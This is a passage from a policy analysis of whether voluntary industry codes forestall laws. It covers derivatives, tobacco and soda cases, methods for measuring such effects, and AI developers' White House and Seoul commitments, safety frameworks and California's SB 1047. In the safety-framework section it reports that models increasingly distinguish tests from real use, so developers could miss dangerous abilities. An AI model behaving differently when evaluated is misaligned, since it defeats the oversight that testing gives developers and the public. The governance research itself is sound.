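The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, concluded in 2011 that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to it and that the 2000 act had been a key turning point. Six of the ten commissioners supported the report. Three dissenters rejected too little regulation as the main explanation, partly because European countries with different rules had similar credit booms and bank failures. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy and argued that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps. The disagreement matters because, even if a voluntary code forestalled a law, it didn't cause the crisis unless that law would have prevented it.

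Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives*, the act required dealers to register and all swaps to be reported to central databases. Some swaps had to trade on an exchange or similar platform and go through a clearing house, which collects cash to cover losses as they build up. Regulators were to set capital and collateral requirements for the rest. G20 leaders had agreed on similar rules in September 2009, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Implementing OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2010).

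Dealers had already started doing some of this voluntarily. For about five years, supervisors had been pressing them to make written pledges on how they processed trades. The latest pledges, in March 2010, covered transparency, central clearing and standard contracts, according to FX Markets' *Future of OTC operational commitments under review*. The 2010 act therefore seems partly to have written these commitments into law, although dealers made the later pledges when they could see that binding rules were likely.

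### Did the codes hold off a law?

The case that self-policing forestalled regulation is strongest for 1994 to 1996. Levitt made any request for a law depend on the talks with dealers, which produced a framework, and he never asked for a law. When the House banking committee postponed work on the Gonzalez-Leach bill, Gay Evans, chairwoman of the swaps industry's trade association, said legislators had realised that the industry was working with regulators, as reported in American Banker's *Postponement of regulatory bill seen as boon for swaps market*. Evans had an obvious interest in saying this, but GAO did not. Tsingou (2003), in *Transnational policy communities and financial governance*, likewise argues that regulators' acceptance of the Group of Thirty study helped the industry resist calls for much stricter regulation after the losses of the mid-1990s.

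Timing is a problem for this account. All six bills of 1994 had failed before the Derivatives Policy Group announced its framework, so only the Group of Thirty's code and the firms' offer could have affected them. The bills also seem to have had little chance of passing. An industry official said that their sponsors did not appear to have the votes, according to American Banker's *Markey and Dingell will draft derivatives bill in wake of GAO report*. In the November elections, Republicans who had campaigned for less regulation won both houses of Congress, and Markey and Gonzalez lost their chairmanships. A law still had a powerful supporter in Leach, who became chairman of the House banking committee, but the bills of 1995 and 1996 got no further.

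Lobbying plausibly helped keep derivatives unregulated throughout the period, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the industry's codes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008, though most of this probably concerned subjects other than derivatives. Lobbyists could also cite a code as an argument against regulation, in which case lobbying and self-regulation worked together.

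Disputes between agencies also blocked legislation. In 1996 a bipartisan Senate bill to reform the futures law stalled over which currency and other contracts the law should exclude. Government Executive's *Regulatory Turf War* (1996) described a ten-year struggle involving at least eight agencies. But the bill was meant to make regulation more efficient, and dealers might have welcomed it. The dispute also does not explain the 2000 act, which passed after the main agencies had agreed with one another.

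Fear that swap contracts would become void explains the events of 1998 to 2000 better than the industry's codes do. Trillions of dollars of swaps depended on an exemption, and even a list of questions from the CFTC could raise doubts about their validity. Congress could have removed those doubts by declaring the contracts valid and still regulated the dealers in the same law, as it did in 2010.

Congress's choice not to regulate dealers in 2000 owed more to free-market conviction than to self-policing. Greenspan opposed a law in 1994, before the Derivatives Policy Group existed, and he opposed one after the Long-Term Capital Management crisis had shown how poorly counterparties could police each other. A better or worse code would probably not have changed his mind, though it could have changed Levitt's. Without the framework, the SEC might have asked Congress for authority over the securities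 firms' derivatives affiliates in 1995, just after the losses at Orange County and Barings. The new Congress would quite possibly have refused. If so, the framework did not prevent a law, and it gave the agencies quarterly information that they had no power to demand.

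## How can anyone measure whether a code prevented a law?

The counterfactual is what would have happened to a law if there had been no code. Researchers cannot observe it, so they have to estimate it from other industries, places or times. The most obvious way is to compare industries that have codes with industries that don't, but this can make codes that prevent laws appear to cause them.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

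Imagine 20 industries. Ten face a high threat, with a 60 per cent chance of a law if they do nothing, and ten face a low threat, with a 10 per cent chance. Firms mostly adopt codes when they are worried, so eight of the high-threat industries have a code and only two of the low-threat ones do. Suppose each code halves the chance of a law.

| Threat | Code | Industries | Chance of a law | Expected laws |
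|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 8 | 30% | 2.4 |
| High | No | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Low | Yes | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Low | No | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |

On average, laws follow in 2.5 of the ten industries with codes and in 2 of the ten without, a total of 4.5. With no codes at all there would be 7, so the codes prevent 2.5 laws. Yet codes seem to make laws more likely when the two groups are compared, because the rate is 25 per cent with codes and 20 per cent without.

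The solution is to compare industries that face the same threat of legislation, but this requires an accurate measure of the threat. Suppose a researcher misclassifies one in five industries, both among those with codes and among those without. Among industries labelled high-threat, laws then follow in about 29 per cent of those with codes and 35 per cent of those without, so codes seem to reduce the chance of a law by much less than half. Among those labelled low-threat, the figures are 17.5 and 13 per cent, so codes still seem to make laws more likely.

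Comparing industries with and without codes can also overstate how effective codes are. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms don't adopt a code if campaigning for a law costs so little that preventing the campaign would be too expensive. If many industries are in that position, the group without codes will include a lot of laws that no code could have stopped.

### Four outcomes to measure

A code may prevent a law, delay it, weaken it or serve as its model, and measuring each effect requires a different comparison.

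Whether a researcher records "no law" depends on when the study ends. India's health ministry planned to introduce a comprehensive tobacco bill in December 1994, and the industry promoted a voluntary advertising code instead. Parliament passed a law in 2003 (Yadav and Glantz, 2022, *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*). A researcher who ended a study in 2000 would have recorded no law, but continuing until 2004 would have shown a long delay.

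To show that a law was weakened, a researcher needs evidence of what it would otherwise have contained, such as an earlier draft. In 1992 a Lebanese parliamentary committee began discussing health warnings that would cover 20 per cent of a cigarette packet and change regularly. Nakkash and Lee (2009) report in *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* that the rule adopted in 1995 set no size for the warnings on packets and did not require them to change. The tobacco companies lobbied hard during those three years but did not circulate a draft of their voluntary marketing code until October 1995, so the code can hardly explain why the warnings became weaker.

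Companies' private forecasts are another possible baseline. At a 1969 meeting in Hamburg, British American Tobacco expected West Germany to restrict advertising and require warning labels, maximum tar levels and minimum filter standards. The 1974 law banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, far less than the industry had expected, according to *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of West German cigarette advertising. German manufacturers had already been willing to give up television advertising if the pressure became too great. But a company may overestimate the threat of regulation, so the gap between its forecast and the law is not necessarily the result of anything it did.

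A code may both delay a law and serve as its model, as the American toy standard shows. A study that records only one outcome for each case will miss one of these effects.

### Finding a proxy for the threat

Nobody can observe the background threat directly, so researchers look for something that varies with it. Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups, because members care about pollution and can campaign more easily through an existing organisation. For each American state from 1987 to 1992, the researchers counted members of the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council per thousand residents. They then divided releases of the 17 chemicals in the 33/50 programme by the output of the seven industries that produced most of those releases.

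Pollution might also affect membership, for example if people who care about the environment move to cleaner states. To deal with this, Maxwell and colleagues predicted each state's membership from other characteristics, including education and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote, and used the prediction instead of the actual figure.

They found that one more member per thousand residents went with a fall of 0.018 in releases per unit of output, about 5 per cent of the average state's 0.357. The effect is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level but small, given that the average state had only 2.2 members per thousand and one more is an increase of almost half. Releases per unit of output also fell by 0.033 a year regardless of membership. A separate comparison found that states with more members made larger cuts over the whole period, after allowing for how dirty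 they were in 1987.

The method works only if characteristics such as education and voting affect pollution through membership alone, which is doubtful. States with many graduates may also attract cleaner factories or elect governments that enforce existing rules more strictly. Maxwell and colleagues also treated the 17 chemicals as unregulated, although Congress had ordered air standards for them in November 1990. Companies could have made some of the later reductions to prepare for a law that had already passed.

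Innes and Sam used a similar proxy for individual firms, the Sierra Club's membership in the states where each firm had plants. Their estimates imply that a firm's releases were roughly 3 per cent lower when membership was 10 per cent higher. But plants in states with more members were also somewhat more likely to face enforcement action under the Clean Air Act. A firm in such a state might therefore have cut its releases more from fear of a penalty under existing law than from fear of a campaign for a new law.

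Both studies measure whether a threat makes firms restrain themselves, which must happen for codes to forestall laws, but not whether that restraint then made a law less likely. A full test would have to show that states where firms cut more later passed fewer or weaker laws on toxic chemicals than other states under the same threat.

### Comparing places and dates

Researchers can also compare a state or country that has a code with one that doesn't, but this is informative only if the two would otherwise have moved towards a law at about the same pace. Nakkash and Lee list 13 countries, from Morocco to Iran, that had restricted tobacco advertising by 2009, when Lebanon still had no restrictions on direct advertising. The Lebanese industry had a voluntary code, but Lebanon also had a civil war, repeated political crises and an advertising sector that served the whole Arab world, any of which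 could have held up a law.

Countries also influence one another. Yadav and Glantz write that tobacco companies fought India's bill partly because a strong law there might spread to other countries. If they were right, a code that stopped a law in one country would also have made a law less likely in a neighboring country, and comparing the two would understate the code's effect.

A national code applies in every state, so no state without the code is available for comparison. By August 2005, 38 American states had considered school nutrition bills that year and 15 had enacted some, according to California Healthline's *Beverage Companies To Announce Voluntary Guidelines To Limit Sale of Soda*. That month the soft drinks industry announced voluntary guidelines that limited soft drinks to half of the selection in high schools. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group,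 had found that soft drinks already made up only about 45 per cent of what high school vending machines offered (Education Week, 2005). In May 2006 the industry announced a stricter agreement that removed all full-sugar soft drinks from high schools (Education Week, 2006).

The industry made its first offer while states were passing laws and a stronger one nine months later. This timing fits the economic models if the threat of legislation was growing, but it is only evidence that the threat affected the code. To show that the code affected the laws, a researcher would need to know how many of the other 23 states would have legislated without it. Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Debates from four states over selling soda in schools* examined the arguments over bills in Connecticut, Maryland, Indiana and Massachusetts in 2006. Such research can show whether a bill's opponents cited the agreement,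 but they might have won without it.

Dates are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. British American Tobacco's director for India knew by October 1994 that the government had postponed the tobacco bill for a year, and the government withdrew the bill in early 1995. The industry did not release its code until January 1996, so the finished code cannot have caused either decision. But the industry was already offering self-regulation, and that offer may have contributed.

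### Share prices

Investors lose money if they misjudge the chance of a costly law, so share prices reflect their estimate of that chance. A researcher can use the rest of the market to estimate how much a company's shares would have moved without the announcement on the day it announced a code, and attribute the difference between that estimate and the actual movement to the announcement.

Suppose a law would cost an industry $10 billion, and a code costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of the law from 50 to 30 per cent. The industry saves an expected $2 billion and pays $1 billion, so its market value should rise by $1 billion. But the value would rise by the same amount if the code had no effect on the law and brought in $2 billion of extra profit from customers, before its cost. The value would hardly change if investors had already expected the code, and it could fall if the announcement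 convinced them that a law was closer than they had thought.

The share-price studies that Maxwell and colleagues cite examine the effects of publishing pollution data, not the effects of codes. Hamilton found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published their toxic releases. Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investors may have feared new regulation, but they could equally have feared lawsuits or clean-up costs.

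### Comparing texts

If a law copies a code, the two texts should share definitions, thresholds and procedures that appear nowhere else. Researchers need dated drafts of both to establish which came first, because firms that have seen a bill may copy its easier parts into a code. Both texts may also draw on an older source, such as an international standard.

India's 2003 law built on the provisions of the ministry's 1994 bill. It banned tobacco advertising, while the industry's code would have allowed advertising and regulated its content. The law's text is therefore much more consistent with the code delaying the law than with the code preparing the way for it. If the law had repeated the code's rules about who may appear in an advertisement, that would have suggested that the industry shaped it.

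A textual match is evidence of where the wording came from, but not of whether the legislature would have acted sooner or chosen stricter wording without the code.

### Following the documents

Internal documents can show what companies hoped a code would do. Historians of tobacco regulation have unusually good evidence because millions of pages of company papers became public, largely through American lawsuits. Yadav and Glantz retrieved 1,982 documents and analysed 103. Nakkash and Lee reviewed 2,340 documents and interviewed 20 people, including officials and industry representatives.

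The Lebanese papers state the industry's motive explicitly. In 1995 a regional tobacco association proposed a code that companies could use as "a demonstration of responsibility" if the government proposed further legislation. In 2000 industry representatives planned to offer concessions, preferably voluntary ones, and hoped to "put the matter to bed" for many years. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements were ineffective.

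But the interviews suggest another motive. Ramsay Najjar, a former president of Lebanon's advertising association, said the market leaders wanted to stop advertising so that new brands could not take their customers. The chairman of the parliamentary health committee agreed. A code can serve both purposes, and the papers don't show which mattered more.

Evidence of what companies wanted also doesn't show that they got it. In India, the tobacco companies lobbied ministers through trade unions, growers and the British High Commission, and obtained legal opinions that an advertising ban was unconstitutional. An expert committee on the economics of tobacco, due to report in July 1995, finished in May 2000. The country also had three general elections between 1996 and 1999. The code was one tactic among many, and the documents cannot show how many of the nine years it accounts for.

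Tobacco companies could also block a law without a code. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that their international committee, ICOSI, helped defeat a Swiss ban on cigarette advertising between 1978 and 1980. At the time, ICOSI was refusing requests to write a marketing code, partly because it feared breaking antitrust law.

Researchers' search terms also affect what they find in an archive. Yadav and Glantz's included "voluntary code", so codes were bound to feature prominently in their results. The best evidence would come from the people who decided the bill's fate, especially if they recorded their reasons at the time and had nothing to gain from praising the industry. GAO's explanation of why it stopped recommending regulation of derivatives dealers is useful because GAO had wanted that regulation, but its value is limited because Congress decided the fate of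 the bills.

### Signs of forestalling and signs of preparation

When there are too few cases for statistics, as with the laws on frontier AI developers, researchers have to rely on how firms and legislators behave. This table lists signs that a code is holding off a law or preparing the way for one, though none of them is conclusive.

| What happens | Which reading it favours | What else could explain it |
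|---|---|---|
| Officials drop a bill and cite the code | Forestalling | The bill lacked the votes anyway |
| Firms weaken the code soon after a bill fails | Forestalling | The promise cost more than they expected |
| Firms fight a bill that requires only what they promised | Forestalling | They fear lawsuits or inflexible wording |
| A bill copies definitions that first appeared in the code | Preparation | The code also delayed the bill |
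| Officials use data gathered under the code to set legal limits | Preparation | They could have required the data earlier |
| Firms support a bill that extends their promise to competitors | Preparation | They want to avoid a stricter bill |

A firm's reaction to a bill that would make its own promise legally binding is especially useful evidence of whether it means to keep that promise. Suppose that keeping the promise costs $10 million a year and that a law would add $1 million of paperwork. A firm that already keeps its promise would have to spend an extra $1 million a year under the law, and might gain if its competitors had to spend more. A firm that spends only $3 million on the promise would have to spend an extra $8 million. Strong opposition therefore suggests that the firm isn't doing what it said, or wants to remain free to stop.

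An honest firm may still have good reasons to object to a law. A law can bring penalties for small mistakes, and it is much harder to revise than a company policy. The firm's objections to particular clauses are more informative than its overall position. A firm that asks for a clearer definition is easier to believe than one that accepts every duty but opposes any means of enforcing it.

Support for codification is also ambiguous. According to tobacco company documents quoted by Nakkash and Lee, Philip Morris was willing to negotiate health warnings in countries that had none, because it might then get mild ones and forestall a stronger law. A former head of Lebanon's tobacco control programme also recalled that Philip Morris and British American Tobacco had asked for government backing to stop tobacco advertising, which would have suited them if Najjar was right about newcomers.

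Support from an industry's critics can be better evidence. Education Week (2007) reported that the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which had dismissed the first soft drink guidelines, could support writing the later ones into law. By then the code had apparently become strict enough to serve as a starting point for legislation. Federal rules on drinks sold in schools followed in 2014, but that does not show whether the code hastened or delayed them.

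Some common observations provide little evidence of whether a code prevented a law. Firms adopt codes when a bill is approaching, whether or not the codes stop it from passing. A firm's statement that its code makes a law unnecessary shows what the firm wants legislators to believe, but they may not believe it. Even if a law eventually passes, the code may have delayed it for years.

### Why few studies reach legislation

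Most researchers study pollution or opinion because far more data is available on these than on legislation. Innes and Sam had 1,879 annual observations of firms' toxic releases. Survey experiments such as those of Malhotra and colleagues can remove the selection problem by randomly assigning who receives news of a code, but they measure attitudes. A legislature cannot randomly assign codes to industries, and a national law on a given subject may pass only once in a generation.

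Even a large effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a code cuts the chance of a law from 60 to 30 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting this effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 42 industries with codes and 42 without, all facing the same high threat of legislation. Studying state laws would provide more cases, but states copy one another's bills and many codes are national, so 50 states provide much less evidence than 50 independent cases would.

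Records of legislation also leave out bills that were never introduced. If campaigners or officials decide not to draft a bill because of a code, researchers have no vote or text to analyse. A study of bills would therefore miss the code's greatest successes and count mainly the cases in which the industry had already failed to keep the subject off the agenda.

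## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

Before their White House pledge of September 2026, AI developers made two main sets of promises to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They have only partly kept these promises. The leading companies publish test results and safety frameworks, but some signatories have never published a framework, and four major developers have weakened or withdrawn their strictest promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

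### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

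The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) contains eight commitments. Companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, publish each major model's abilities and limits, study harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The last commitment barely restrains companies, since a company that sells AI would want to do it anyway.

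In the July text, the commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. A company could therefore release a model as strong as GPT-4 without red-teaming it and not break the commitments. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Under the 2023 text, the commitments are temporary. Companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". But the text does not specify who decides whether a law covers the same issues, or whether a state law, such as California's later requirement to publish a safety framework, counts. It also does not require signatories to support any bill.

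### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This list was more international, with Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

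*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced by AGORA) repeats the eight White House commitments almost word for word as best practice. Its main addition is a promise by each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if it reached one. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

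Unlike the 2023 text, the Seoul text has no clause about future law. Under it, companies need only set thresholds that fit international agreements their home government has joined, and give governments a say in setting them "as appropriate". Companies may also let their approaches "evolve in the future" if they publish their reasons. This allowance covers every numbered paragraph, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy, so a company can arguably drop even that promise without breaking the agreement.

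### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company sets a threshold, which is an ability that would make severe harm much more likely, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. It tests new models to see how close they are to the threshold. If a model crosses it, the company has to have stronger safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection for the model's weights.

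One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because models could then improve faster than people can make them safe. According to Anthropic's change log for the policy, a model crosses this threshold if it doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one.

No single test can measure that. In February 2026, Anthropic applied an earlier version of the threshold and decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that such decisions depended on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Testing in general has also become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

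By November the judgement was even closer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but they show how much discretion a company has in deciding when a threshold has been met.

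How a company responds to crossing a threshold is also partly its own choice. Under the policy in force until February 2026, crossing the earlier threshold would have required Anthropic to identify in writing the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 30 November 2026 the company went much further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral", so the framework apparently did not require the pause.

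Anthropic made each of these decisions itself. In April 2026, it gave outsiders some influence by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Other companies' arrangements are looser. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

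### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the 2023 promises. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. For example, it covers the security of model weights with three questions: whether the company describes its cybersecurity for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

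The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and no other signatory scored above 53. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. The forum publishes guidance that may help its members comply, but they are also large companies that can afford to document what they do, so the gap is weak evidence of the forum's effect.

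Weight security had the lowest score of the eight commitments, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored second lowest, at 34 per cent, with eight companies on zero. The low score is odd, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

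Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated media, but their 92 per cent average is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which was still the best result for any commitment. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

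A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, since the details could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each weight-security indicator using public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

The scores can also be too generous. Companies earned a point for publishing a description of a practice, even if nobody had checked the practice itself. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. This was hard to avoid because commitments such as working on "protecting children" set no standard for how much protection is enough.

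The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything. Signatories, like the chemical companies that joined the 33/50 programme, may have promised what they already planned to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments should require companies to report what they did within six months, partly to show whether they had changed their behaviour.

### Have companies kept the Seoul promises?

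Publishing a framework is the easiest Seoul promise to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which uses evidence up to early June, covers nine companies, seven of which had signed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. The table shows the institute's grades for the seven signatories beside Wang and colleagues' scores for the earlier promises.

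| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Framework published by June 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D− |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

The grades come from seven outside reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their weights, since its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised.

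The frameworks that do exist commit companies to fairly little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Low scores are not surprising, because the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

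Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition, and most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. This makes the central Seoul promise very hard to check, because an outsider cannot disprove a company's claim that a model's risk is below the threshold unless the threshold is specific. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework requires.

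### Rewriting the frameworks

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Its public log of the changes makes it the easiest company to follow, and perhaps to criticise. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, although the Seoul text calls for companies to give their reasons publicly.

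Some of Anthropic's changes to its policy came from experience. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The original policy had required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found that it could not predict such a margin with confidence and had relied on rough estimates. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research in two and added another for helping state weapons programmes.

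Other changes reduced what Anthropic had to do. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of attackers that one of its security standards required it to defend against. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

The largest change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. The original policy had required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version dropped that requirement. Some safeguards the company had planned for more powerful models, including a demanding standard of protection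 against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a safety-minded company that stops alone will fall behind. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

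Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, some with outside review, and a public list of dated safety goals. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026. Such a goal is easier to check than a promise to manage risk responsibly, but Anthropic chose the goal, judged its own success and can change the remaining goals.

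Anthropic has retreated from a promise to stop, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but all three made this conditional on other leading companies stopping too.

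### Broken promises or new knowledge?

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some conclude no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, so a company that can rewrite the promise at that point gives up little by making it.

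The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to pause even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for this impression. But it argues that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work. More broadly, it argues that a company writing rules in 2023 for abilities no model yet had was bound to get some of them wrong, and that keeping a bad rule would not make anyone safer.

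This is a good defence of the 2024 changes, because Anthropic had learned that it could not measure the safety margin it had promised. It is a weaker defence of dropping the pause, which Anthropic did mainly because competitors had not made the same promise, something it could have foreseen in 2023. Anthropic also faced no penalty for giving up its promise, whereas the lone volunteer in Dawson and Segerson's model would trigger a tax by stopping.

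Anthropic has since behaved better than the critics might have predicted. Nine months after removing the duty to pause, it paused the general release of new models. But the original promise was about training, which can continue during a pause in releases, and Anthropic can resume releases whenever it chooses. In the same essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would include limits on the pace of AI development, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

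## Did voluntary safety frameworks help defeat California's SB 1047?

Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 cited AI companies' voluntary commitments as a reason to reject it, but there is little evidence that this argument decided the outcome. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September and did not mention the companies' commitments or safety frameworks in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, did not account for how people used them and was not based on evidence.

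### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, two months after the first White House commitments, and introduced it the following February. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In July 2024 Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, so the bill would mainly have affected future models.

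The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to under SB 1047 secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the tests for critical harms, the conditions for a shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol, all specifically enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would also have had to publish a copy, leaving out only material such as trade secrets, and publish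 any significant change within 30 days.

The bill required the developer to test the model before release and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It prohibited the developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled, so a company that had published a model's weights would not have needed a way to switch off other people's copies.

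The state attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order before any harm occurred.

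Many of these duties resembled promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023 or in Seoul in May 2024.

| Duty in SB 1047 | Earlier promise | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Test for severe risks | White House and Seoul | Records that let others repeat the tests |
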